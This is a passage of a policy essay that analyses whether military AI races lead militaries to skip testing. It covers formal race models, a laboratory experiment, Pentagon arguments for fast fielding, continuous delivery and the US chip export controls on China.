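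Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's life, when nobody knows which efforts will succeed, and higher when a new system improves on an existing one. By that standard, the race to improve target-recognition models is more decisive than the race to build an AI system that plans whole campaigns. They also warn that hype alone can do harm, because officials who wrongly believe that a few months' extra effort will secure a breakthrough will give up safety without getting the gain they expect.

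Their other change lets either side's AI cause a disaster, whereas in the basic version only the winner's can. This is closer to military practice, because the United States and China will both field military AI whoever is ahead. When both sides' precautions matter, each side gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer and the risk of disaster rises.

A bigger lead is always safer in the basic game, but not in every model. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Stafford and co-authors, who modeled a race over time, found that a bigger lead lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. One plausible reason for the higher risk is that a state far behind a bitter enemy will gamble on technology it doesn't yet understand.

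Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe several past races. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and would have hundreds as early as 1959, so the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. This is good evidence that a government will rush to catch up with a rival that isn't ahead. It is weaker evidence that racing reduces testing, because it doesn't show that the United States skipped tests.

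The Manhattan Project is a more relevant example. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the government to delay so that scientists could do more calculations and tests. They found the danger improbable, but some still worried until the first test. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the haste partly to fear of a German bomb. But in a footnote they cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who observed that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany had clearly lost. The first test took place in July 1945, two months after the German surrender. The United States was still at war with Japan, but Japan was not close to having a bomb, so by then the project's urgency no longer came from a race.

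### An experiment with a race game

Laboratory evidence on races of this kind is scarce. In older tournament experiments, people often took bigger risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the prize. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reviews that work and adds a test designed around AI.

The researchers recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 per cent chance of ending the game. The player further ahead at the end won a prize worth £2.

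Each Unsafe choice raised the risk that a winner would lose everything earned in the game. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, so a player in the 60 per cent group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 per cent risk.

The experiment did not confirm the predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance. People facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent chose Unsafe about as often as people facing 60 per cent. Their general appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices.

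The findings about competition come from patterns the researchers looked for afterwards. The clearest is that players copied each other. After a rival chose Unsafe, a player's odds of doing the same were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. Even this result falls just short of the usual significance threshold in the type of analysis the researchers had planned.

The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people less careful. When both players had just chosen Safe, players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often, but this result was significant in only one of the two versions of the full analysis. For players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimate is in the opposite direction, with those who were ahead choosing Unsafe more often.

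Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show that people take more risks in a race than they would alone. Players also saw each other's choices after every round. Militaries rarely see each other's test reports, so officials would have to copy what they believe the other side is doing. Such a belief can enter policy without any public evidence about how Chinese testers work. The White House memorandum of June 2026, for example, claims that competitors have little regard for human oversight.

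### How well the game fits military fielding

Unlike the game, military fielding has no end point at which one side wins. A side that fields a launcher-finding model a year late is worse off that year but hasn't lost permanently. Emery-Xu and colleagues make this point about conventional weapons. They expect little corner-cutting on safety in a race for a better fighter jet or tank, even between bitter rivals, because the side that comes second loses so little. This corresponds to a low e in the game.

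Most military AI in use today resembles the better tank, so the theory predicts only mild pressure. But leaders who believe that AI will decide who dominates the world will act as if e were close to 1, whether or not they are right. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that the leader in AI would be "the ruler of the world".

Militaries also field new models repeatedly. One that releases a faulty model this year can correct it next year, so a mistake is less final than in the game. Repetition can also encourage restraint, but only if each side can see the other's caution and reward it with its own. Each new version also brings another deadline, so a small temptation to skip tests returns every few months.

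The largest gap between the game and military practice concerns who gets hurt. In the game a disaster harms both sides equally, while a faulty weapon does much of its damage to the army that depends on it. Armstrong and colleagues don't work out that case, but it takes only a small change to their rules. Suppose that a failure leaves the other side ahead instead of harming everyone. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can wait, and will end up ahead with probability 1 − s, the chance that the leader's system fails. If it overtakes, it ends up ahead with a probability of about s − D, the chance that its own hurried system works. Overtaking pays only if

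s − D > 1 − s, which simplifies to s > (1 + D)/2.

With D = 0.3 the leader can now choose s = 0.65 whatever the level of enmity, whereas the fiercest rivals in the original game chose 0.3. Militaries that suffer from their own failures therefore have a good selfish reason to test, though they still stop short of complete safety. An agreement on full testing also becomes harder to reach, because it would help only the leader, and the follower would give up its chance of gaining from the leader's mistakes.

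This calculation treats a military as one person who suffers from a bad decision. A real official may win praise for fielding a system quickly and move to another job before it fails in combat. Soldiers then suffer the consequences, and the official's incentives look more like those in the original game.

The racing argument is strongest for systems whose failure could start or widen a war, such as tools that warn of an attack or recommend a response. It is weaker for a drone whose failure means only a missed target, because the military service that bought it has a strong incentive to discover the fault before a war.

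### From the model to policy

Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, gave the argument its best-known military form in *Technology Roulette*, a 2018 report for the Center for a New American Security. Danzig accepts that the United States has good reasons to want superior technology, but argues that superiority is not the same as security. Complex and opaque systems will have accidents and interact in ways that nobody planned, and deterrence can't prevent this because it only discourages deliberate attacks. Rivals also copy new technology, often with lower safety standards, so an American advance can expose Americans to other countries' mistakes.

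Danzig expects militaries to lose control of some systems however carefully they prepare, and he doubts that keeping a human in the loop will help much. Because his case doesn't depend on shortened tests, his report better supports the claim that a technology race is dangerous than the claim that it reduces testing. The report still gives rivals a reason to cooperate, because each has a stake in the other's precautions.

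In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, argues against the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He writes about AI regulation in general, not weapons testing, but defenders of faster fielding often rely on the three assumptions he rejects.

One claim is that hurrying produces a lasting lead. Abiri answers that AI capabilities spread too fast for that, and reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. According to the race model, short-lived leads may not ease the pressure to race. Governments ought to care less about winning a lead that vanishes within months, but a short lead also leaves less room for precautions, so a government that still dreads losing will cut more of them. In the formula s = D/e, safety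 (s) improves only if the dread of losing (e) falls faster than the lead (D).

The racing argument also assumes that rules slow developers down. Abiri argues that good rules often speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty, though much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation. If he is right, and the same holds for weapons testing, a military would gain no time by skipping tests and would have no reason to skip them, however close its rival. Rivalry could still damage testing if officials wrongly thought that tests were slowing them down and cut them.

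Abiri disputes the remaining assumption, that deregulation makes a country safer overall. He thinks it makes the country less safe, because it makes cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons easier for everyone, including the country's enemies. Few of those harms come from military systems, so this part of his argument is less relevant to how armed forces test them.

Some advocates of racing use the same logic to reach the opposite conclusion. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a large lead so that it could later "cash in" part of it to make AI safe (discussed in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). The formula partly supports his argument, since a larger D allows a higher s.

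Rendall and colleagues reply that a race takes time and resources away from safety research, and that the current administration has shown little interest in using a lead to improve safety. Their argument applies only partly to ordinary military systems, because it concerns AI that surpasses humans at nearly everything, where they think the stakes include human survival. But their second point reveals an assumption in the model, which is that the leader uses its whole lead for precautions because it values nothing else it could do with that lead. A real military could use the lead to build more weapons or get further ahead.

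Anthropic, the civilian American company that develops the Claude AI models, has written a similar calculation into its rules. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped that pledge when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its willingness to stop now openly depends on something like D. The parallel is close but limited, because the policy concerns pausing development rather than skipping tests. Anthropic's competitors also include other American companies, so its choice shows that competition can weaken a safety commitment even without a foreign rival.

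## The case that fielding slowly is the greater danger

The Pentagon's current leaders agree that military AI is a race, but they worry much more about losing than about the risks of racing. Secretary Hegseth made this view policy on 9 January 2026, when he signed the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, that "speed wins", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

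Hegseth did not define alignment. AI researchers use the word for how closely a system's behaviour matches what people want from it, and he probably meant the same. If so, he was accepting some misbehaviour in exchange for speed. But his previous sentence is about cycle times and adoption rates, so he may have meant agreement among the Pentagon's offices, which would be less alarming.

Three days later he defended the strategy at SpaceX's launch site in Texas. According to the Department of War's transcript, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, he said the Pentagon was done running "a peacetime science fair" while its potential adversaries ran "a wartime arms race". He complained that a department that never accepts failure never learns, and announced that the Pentagon would now treat barriers in testing, network authorization and contracting as "operational risks". On this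 view, a slow test endangers troops much as a faulty weapon does, and anyone who wants the test must justify the delay.

This view predates the current administration. In May 2023, the Pentagon's chief information officer, John Sherman, publicly answered "No" to calls for a six-month pause in AI development (Demarest, 2023, *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says*).

The full argument combines four claims. China will field military AI whatever Washington does. Being behind in a war leads to more deaths than faulty software does. Troops who use a system find its faults faster than testers do beforehand. And much of the existing review is slow or repeats earlier work.

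### China will not wait

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, made this argument about China on 23 September 2026, hours before President Xi arrived in the United States. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for slower AI development, and Senator Bernie Sanders had just introduced a bill to pause it. According to MeriTalk, Stanley conceded that adopting any technology carries risks but said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach".

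The best support for the claim is that China has its own reasons to hurry. The Cipher Brief, a national security site, reported in June 2026 that American intelligence agencies regard China as the most capable competitor in AI and believe it wants to overtake the United States by 2030. If that ambition doesn't depend on what Washington does, American restraint will not lead China to slow down.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave another reason to move quickly at the 2025 Reagan National Defense Forum. He worried that Beijing could make AI a national priority from the top down and connect its data faster than the United States could, according to the Reagan Foundation's unofficial transcript, *Deterrence by Design* (2025). Horacio Rozanski, who runs the defence contractor Booz Allen, added that the idea of defeating China by slowing it down had "proven to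 be not true". Anyone who agrees with him will not expect chip controls to give the Pentagon more time for testing. Booz Allen sells AI services to the government, so it gains when the Pentagon buys faster.

The main objection is that the claim supports fielding AI but not skipping tests. A country that tests a drone for three more months still gets the drone, so it has not disarmed. Stanley was also rejecting proposals to slow the development of advanced AI in general, not the testing of military systems before troops use them. Those proposals were not all unilateral, since Sanders had asked Trump and Xi to negotiate an international pause.

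Michael's best-known line from the forum is similarly limited, because it is not evidence about how the PLA tests its weapons. When he said that "the adversary has no rules on this, none", the panel was discussing AI agents that break into computer networks, and his example was an attack on an American AI company.

Pentagon leaders also say that the United States is ahead. In November 2026 Michael said China was six months to a year behind in AI development, according to the Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon's Emil Michael Says*, a Wall Street Journal report. A country with that lead has time for some testing. The Cipher Brief counters that a short lead in models means little because armed forces take years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official who now works for a security company, told the site that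 once both sides' models are good enough, the advantage goes to the side that deploys them faster. This is a good argument for starting early. But if a military needs years to absorb a new tool, a few months of testing are a small part of the total, and some of the testing can be done while units are training.

### The cost of being behind

Michael's example of falling behind is drones. He said in November that the war in Ukraine had caught the United States "flat-footed". By his account, the country made about 1,000 drones under the previous administration and now has a stockpile of about 500,000, while Ukraine expects to build between eight and ten million this year. An army that meets an enemy with drones on that scale, without drones or defences against them, will lose soldiers whom even unreliable equipment might have saved.

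Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, told the Reagan forum that he was confident of winning a conflict but concerned about the toll. He argued that commanders must take a little more legal risk to reduce the physical risk to their troops. He added that anyone who wants to move fast must be ready for something bad to happen and accept responsibility for it.

Whether he is right about a particular system depends heavily on how soon a war is likely. Suppose that a system with a hidden fault would save 2,000 lives in a war, that six months of testing would remove the fault and raise the figure to 2,200, and that nobody would find the fault otherwise. The military expects to use the system for ten years and to fight at most one war in that time. (All of these numbers are invented.)

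| Chance of war each year | Expected lives lost by waiting six months | Expected lives saved by removing the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 35 |
| 20% | 211 | 157 |

The middle column is the chance of war during the six months of testing, multiplied by 2,000. The last column is the chance that war comes later, multiplied by 200. Testing first saves more lives when war is unlikely, and fielding at once saves more when war is close. Hegseth's instruction to weigh risks "as if we were at war" therefore decides much of the question in advance, because officials who follow it assume the conditions that favour fielding at once.

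The calculation leaves out several things that could change the answer. Testing first is worth much less if troops would find the fault themselves within a year, and much more if the fault could start a war, as a false warning of an attack might. The table also assumes that the faulty system is better than nothing, and a target-recognition model that picks out friendly vehicles as targets might not be. Finally, it does not separate soldiers from civilians, and a commander who counts only his own troops' lives will accept faults that mostly kill other people.

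The drone example is also a weaker argument against testing than it looks. Michael explained the American failure by saying "we just didn't imagine it". A military that didn't foresee the need for cheap drones would have been short of them even if it had done no testing. His example shows that being behind is dangerous, but it gives no evidence that testing puts a military behind.

### Learning from use

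Under Hegseth's strategy, the military would judge AI tools by "continuous field experimentation". Operators would get a tool early, report problems within days, and receive updates faster than an enemy can adapt. Michael had described a similar approach to drones in August 2025, saying that troops could test them and the military could quickly field the best, according to Air University's *DOD Official Says AI, Other Innovations Will Transform Future Warfighting*.

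Many software companies already work in roughly this way, through a practice called continuous delivery:

1. Developers change the software in small steps, so that when something breaks they know which change to suspect.
2. Automated tests check each new version, including for faults that appeared in earlier ones. Engineers call this step continuous testing.
3. The company gives the version to a small share of its users and monitors errors, complaints and how often people discard the results.
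4. If the version does well, everyone gets it. If not, the company rolls it back, which means returning users to the previous version, often within minutes.

This method can find faults that a test before release would probably miss. Suppose a chatbot makes a certain dangerous error once in 10,000 uses. A thousand trials would have only about a 10 per cent chance (1 − 0.9999^1000) of producing the error at least once. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI models, had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). If 1 per cent of them tried a new version once each, the error would occur about twice on average and would have an 86 per cent chance of occurring at least once, though somebody would still have to notice it.

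Continuous delivery suits office tools, whose mistakes a person can usually catch and correct. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a team that worked with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, to build an AI agent that cut a cybersecurity task from 100 hours to 15. The Army also took less than three months to develop a chatbot that answers recruiters' questions about paperwork. If the chatbot recommends the wrong form, someone can fix the application, and the Army can switch the chatbot off. These results are promising, but they measure time saved, not how often the tools are wrong.

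Some testing after fielding is necessary in any case. Jordan Kane and Hamza Chaudhry, who criticize the Pentagon's haste, agree that generative AI has made "test now, deploy forever" obsolete, because the models do many tasks and keep changing. Their paper, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026), calls for more capacity for evaluation, not a return to the old system.

The method works much less well for weapons. Rolling back a targeting model can't undo a strike. Feedback is also slower, because a unit may need weeks to learn what it hit, or may never find out. In September 2026 Michael contrasted rules that regulate AI before its release with laws that hold companies responsible when products fail, according to BOL News' *Pentagon's Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. He was talking about commercial AI and preferred the second approach.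 That approach makes most sense where someone can repair or pay for the damage, which is often impossible after a strike on the wrong building.

Peacetime use also teaches operators little about rare events. A missile-warning system may run for years without a real attack. Its operators will learn about false alarms but almost nothing about the attacks it would miss. More time in service won't fill that gap, so testers have to create realistic attacks on a range or in a simulation.

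A competent enemy keeps some of its jamming and decoys secret until the fighting starts, so years of peacetime use won't reveal how a system copes with them. When war begins, every unit with the same model may encounter the same fault on the same day. Engineers may be unable to send a correction if the enemy has cut communications, and going back to the previous version won't help if it has the same weakness. Hegseth's plan for quarterly combat exercises would help because it pits systems against a thinking opponent before a war. But these exercises are a form of testing before use, so they support his critics' argument as well as his own.

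The war in Ukraine shows that soldiers can learn from use even when the systems are weapons. Ukrainian forces fight every day, many of their drones are cheap enough to lose, and operators often see the result immediately through the drone's camera. If a fault makes one of these drones miss, Ukraine loses one drone and the designers learn something. The United States is not fighting China, so it can't learn about Chinese defences this way, and it would not want to learn about an expensive missile by losing dozens.

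Frequent updates add to the testing burden. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of release. Each version that behaves differently needs about 300 new trials without a failure to show that it fails less than once in 100 uses. A computer can put 300 questions to a chatbot overnight, but testers can't repeat 300 live firings every month.

### Slow and repeated review

Pentagon leaders have good evidence that some review takes too long. Stanley said in September that an authorization to operate, the cybersecurity approval for military networks, can take up to 18 months, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. Offices also repeat one another's work when the official responsible for one network won't accept another network's approval. In his strategy, Hegseth tells officials to accept each other's approvals more quickly, which would save time without removing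 the original check.

Review meant to keep bad equipment away from troops can also keep better equipment from them by discouraging companies from improving their products. At a special operations conference, Michael described the Pentagon's "blue list" of drones that units could buy. Once a company was on the list, it had little reason to improve its drone, because a change could trigger a new certification and the company could lose its place, as Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Asymmetric Edge* reported.

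These examples show that the paperwork is slow, but that is a poor reason to shorten performance tests, because neither example is mainly about whether a system performs its task. An authorization to operate concerns cybersecurity, and the blue list governed what units could buy. Cutting 18 months from a network approval would speed up the fielding of AI a great deal without changing operational testing.

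Those tests can be slow too. GAO reviewed documents from eight weapons programmes for its December 2025 report, GAO-26-107009. Officials in nearly half the programmes said they had not asked testers for advice when they planned how to buy the weapon. Leaving testers out causes delays later. Air Force testers said that in some cases the service spent an extra year negotiating with a contractor for data and computer models that it could have required in the original contract.

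Old testing habits also waste time. Officials at the Air Force Test Center told GAO that testers had not usually shared their findings until the final report was signed, so engineers waited to hear about faults testers had already found. Most programmes also test in sequence, once the design is largely complete and changes are expensive. GAO wants developmental and operational testers to work together in repeated cycles, with advice from users throughout.

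It also recommends digital twins, which are computer models of a particular system that engineers update with data from the real one. A twin lets testers run far more trials than a physical range allows. The Army's test command has already built digital models of its vehicle ranges, and uses them to simulate weather that is absent on the day of a test. This kind of testing can be quicker and more thorough. But a simulation is only as accurate as its data, and data on how an enemy will behave is the hardest to get. Digital twins therefore reduce the need for realistic trials but can't replace them.

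The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and five more in part. The Navy rejected the last, which called for formal agreements on how users would give feedback during testing, although Hegseth's strategy asks for feedback from users. The Pentagon's response also complicates his case because, in November 2025, the department and the Navy complained that GAO's draft had unfairly blamed testing for delays. Two months later, Hegseth named test and evaluation among the blockers to eliminate.

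Officials are trying to speed up review without dropping it. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reported in July that the Pentagon was testing AI agents on parts of the authorization process, because generative AI could write many of the compliance documents that people now type. This could save months if officials still read the documents and check their claims.

### Trust and adoption

Critics of the Pentagon's haste also say that hurried evaluation would slow the adoption of military AI, which should matter to people who want speed. A military gains nothing from a tool its troops don't use, and Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators learn not to trust a model if nobody has worked out how it fails. They think removing barriers was overdue, but they expect the advantage to go to the military that uses AI most broadly, not to the one that fields the most advanced system first.

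Such evaluation would show users which tasks they can trust a model with. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a test of how often language models make things up, in which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. The test dates from April 2025 and today's models may do better, but a soldier can't tell from fluent answers how often a particular tool gives false ones.

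The Pentagon's own schedule suggests that removing barriers is not enough. Hegseth's strategy set a six-month deadline for first demonstrations of seven priority AI projects. By mid-August 2026, according to Kane and Chaudhry, the department had missed that deadline and had made no statement about the projects' status. New projects run late for many reasons, so this doesn't show that poor evaluation caused the delay.

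GenAI.mil is evidence against the argument that distrust slows adoption, at least for office work. Stanley said that perhaps 80,000 people in the department used AI before the portal opened, compared with up to 2 million a week by September. Kane and Chaudhry also warn of the opposite danger, that operators will defer too readily to a model that gives confident recommendations and precise coordinates. In that case, the military would quickly adopt a dangerous tool despite weak evaluation.

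The argument is more convincing for combat systems, because soldiers who see a drone attack the wrong target have strong reason not to launch another. Estes, who stresses the value of fast deployment, also told The Cipher Brief that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle is the gap between a prototype and "trusted operational use", where he said most military AI programmes get stuck.

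## Whether chip controls ease the race or intensify it

Export controls are Washington's most direct attempt to enlarge the American lead in AI, which matters both to people who fear a military AI race and to people who fear losing one. A larger lead might give the Pentagon more time to test its systems. But the controls might also frighten China into hurrying, which would put the Pentagon under more pressure. Nvidia and some officials in the Trump administration favour selling chips to China instead, to keep it dependent on American suppliers.

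### Lead against enmity

The race model of Armstrong and colleagues allows these claims to be compared. In the model, the leader's safety level is s = D/e, where D is its lead and e is enmity, the dread of losing. The leader takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the follower to overtake, so e is the follower's dread. If the United States leads, its safety level depends on the size of its lead and how much Beijing dreads losing. Washington's own hostility matters only if it changes Beijing's dread.

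| Effect of the policy (invented numbers) | Lead (D) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Controls double the lead only | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| Controls double the lead and enmity | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Controls double enmity only | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| Sales cut the lead by a third and halve enmity | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |

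Chip controls improve safety only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity. If they double both, safety does not improve. The dispute is therefore about which grows proportionally more, and nobody has measured either.

The model caps enmity (e) at 1, which strengthens the case for controls between states that are already bitter rivals. If e was 0.9 and the lead (D) was 0.3 before the controls, the leader's safety level was 0.33. Doubling the lead would raise that level to at least 0.6, because e could rise only to 1. But in the model by Stafford and co-authors, a bigger lead raises the risk when enmity is high. Enmity may also exceed 1. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors that officials in an AI race could reason like Cold Warriors who said "Better dead than Red". Taken literally, that slogan means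 preferring disaster to a rival's victory, which would put e above 1.

### Controls as a way to buy time

Gregory Allen argued for the controls in *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, a Biden-era essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He said China planned to buy American AI chips for now and replace them with Chinese ones as soon as possible. The October 2022 controls targeted both parts of this plan by stopping sales of the best chips and withholding the machines needed to make them. Allen saw no realistic chance of talking China out of its plan. If he is right, the controls widen the American lead without adding much hostility, because Beijing had chosen its course before they existed.

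Supporters expect the controls to delay China, not stop it altogether. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, an article for Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, calls them "a delaying tactic that buys the Pentagon time". FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) explains why smuggling doesn't cancel the delay. Training a large model takes weeks of steady work on many matching chips, whereas smuggled chips arrive in small, irregular batches without warranties or updates. Some Chinese executives agree that the controls hurt. Martin Lau, president of the technology company Tencent, said the November 2026 rule on foreign data centres "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

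FDD expects the delay to slow the PLA's work on command systems, autonomy and target recognition. Bresnick is more cautious about target recognition because he concedes that several military uses of AI, particularly those that interpret images, don't necessarily need advanced chips. The launcher-finding model is one example.

Controls may therefore add a good deal to the American lead in systems built on large language models and very little in attack drones. Beijing's resentment is harder to separate by type of system. For drones, the controls could raise enmity without changing the lead, which is the worst row of the table. The danger is smaller than the 70 per cent in that row suggests, because a military that fields a bad drone mostly hurts itself. The controls do hold back some of the most dangerous systems. Bresnick warns that AI advice to commanders, used alongside AI-generated fakes,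 could lead to miscalculation and escalation. Slowing those systems might prevent some accidents even if nobody spent longer testing them.

Some American AI developers also want a longer lead. In a 2024 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a coalition of democracies seek "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in powerful AI, partly by keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that accepted its terms. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 Cairo Review article attacking the controls, the technology analyst Paul Triolo quotes both this essay and Amodei's 2017 warning that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Amodei may have changed his mind, or he may think a wide enough lead would keep the competition from becoming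 that kind of race.

### Controls as a sign of hostility

Triolo and other critics think the controls make the race worse. The controls could convince China that the United States is hostile, drive China to make its own chips, give the United States a lead that it hurries to use, or make China hurry before the gap widens.

Chinese officials describe the controls as hostile. On 17 November 2026 Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called the rule on foreign data centres "typical economic coercion" and accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Chen Hong, who directs an institute at East China Normal University, told the state-run Global Times that American policy was "technological containment" and blamed it on domestic pressure and power struggles between departments (*Chinese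 FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*).

These complaints are about trade and industry, and Guo's remarks, as Xinhua reported them, did not mention military AI or an arms race. Triolo explains how resentment over chips could still make China's leaders more afraid of losing. Many American officials believe that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most mental work as well as people can) will gain a decisive advantage. If they act on that belief by cutting off China's chips, China's leaders have reason to adopt it too, and the arms race becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy. Triolo adds that American blacklists make it harder for Chinese laboratories to attend international AI conferences, and that no worldwide safety rules can work without China.

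He also argues that China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with little or no connection to the PLA. From Beijing's point of view, rules that Washington defends on military grounds mostly hurt ordinary businesses. Bresnick answers that the PLA adopts civilian models, and that DeepSeek's appear repeatedly in its procurement documents. Both descriptions can be accurate. Because civilian models are useful to the PLA, a control narrow enough to reassure Beijing would probably miss much of the military use it was meant to prevent.

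Events in November 2026 are some evidence that a new control need not stop the two governments from talking about military AI. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule on foreign data centres took effect. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), gave no details.

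Xi may have been friendly at his summit with Trump because export controls worried him, so his friendliness doesn't prove that enmity is low. Zhu Feng, a dean at Nanjing University, called the meeting their friendliest of the year but said it would not change the American choice to compete, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. In the same report, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said China needed to stop a "spiral" of export controls and that Trump was its best option for doing so.

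### Whether controls drive China to make its own chips

Song Zhongping, a defence analyst and former PLA instructor, said in October 2023 that more bans would only force Beijing to put more resources into advanced chips, which would help both its military modernization and its space programme (South China Morning Post, *New US export limits on AI chips won't affect PLA immediately*). Legal scholars Liu and Lee (2026) make a similar argument more broadly in *Strategic Stalemates*, saying that controls often unintentionally strengthen Chinese self-reliance and research.

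Supporters of the controls reply that China was trying to build up its own chip industry before the controls began. Allen cites more than $100 billion in chip subsidies that Beijing announced in 2014 and *Made in China 2025*, a 2015 industrial plan to replace most imported chips in key industries. According to The Cipher Brief's *Export controls backfire*, the American chip industry's trade association puts Chinese state funding at well over $150 billion for 2014 to 2030.

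The dates prove that the October 2022 controls didn't start the programme, but the controls may still have changed it. Allen writes that China "doubled down" after the trade war and the sanctions on the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei during Trump's first term, so American pressure had already increased the effort once. The Cipher Brief reports that Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment jumped by more than 53 per cent in early 2025, soon after the December 2024 controls on such equipment, while overall chip investment dipped slightly. It's unclear from the timing alone whether firms were stocking up in case Washington went further or carrying out plans they already had.

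Bresnick's reply is stronger because it concerns further controls rather than the first ones. Beijing already expects that Washington could cut off its chips at any time, and will keep subsidizing its own industry whether or not Washington relaxes the rules this year. Another control would therefore add little to China's effort to build that industry, but would still deprive it of chips. This is a good argument about what to do now, but it is less useful as a defence of the whole policy, because years of American restrictions helped create the expectation it relies on.

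A bigger Chinese effort to make chips doesn't guarantee more of them. Bresnick reports that Huawei will make about 750,000 of its newest AI chips this year, which he estimates will provide less than 1 per cent of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce. China still can't make the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. So the controls will probably widen the American lead in computing power for the next few years, but may narrow it after that.

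Engineers who are short of chips can also learn to do more with less. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that DeepSeek still released a strong model at far lower cost than its American competitors, thanks to better memory management and the use of computer-generated data. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) likewise describes both higher costs and more efficient models and software. FDD answers that DeepSeek depended on Nvidia chips that it had bought before the controls or rented abroad. Both explanations can be true, since a company with good chips can still work hard to use them efficiently. Methods that save computing power are especially useful to armed forces, which need to run models on ships and vehicles, so some of what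 Chinese companies learn from the shortage could help the PLA.

### Hurrying to use a lead, and hurrying to beat one

A longer lead might also backfire because a real military, unlike the leader in the race model, wants to use its advantage as well as keep it. Suppose that controls stretch an American lead from six months to twelve. A six-month test would have used up the original lead, but it would now leave the Pentagon six months with a system that China lacks. Skipping the test would give it all twelve. The Pentagon could therefore test without losing its whole lead, but each month of testing would still take away a month in which it alone could use the system. Officials who expect Chinese chipmakers to catch up in a few years have a further reason to hurry, because they may not get such a lead again.

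FDD wants the United States to use the extra time from export controls to, among other things, deploy AI faster than China can. Abiri, who criticizes deregulation in general, says that racing countries accept "permanent risks for temporary benefits", and a lead that depends on export controls is a clear example of a benefit that may be temporary. Triolo, however, notes that some supporters of the controls now think they could take a decade to give American developers a clear advantage. If so, the United States doesn't yet have much of a lead, either to exploit before it disappears or to use for more testing.

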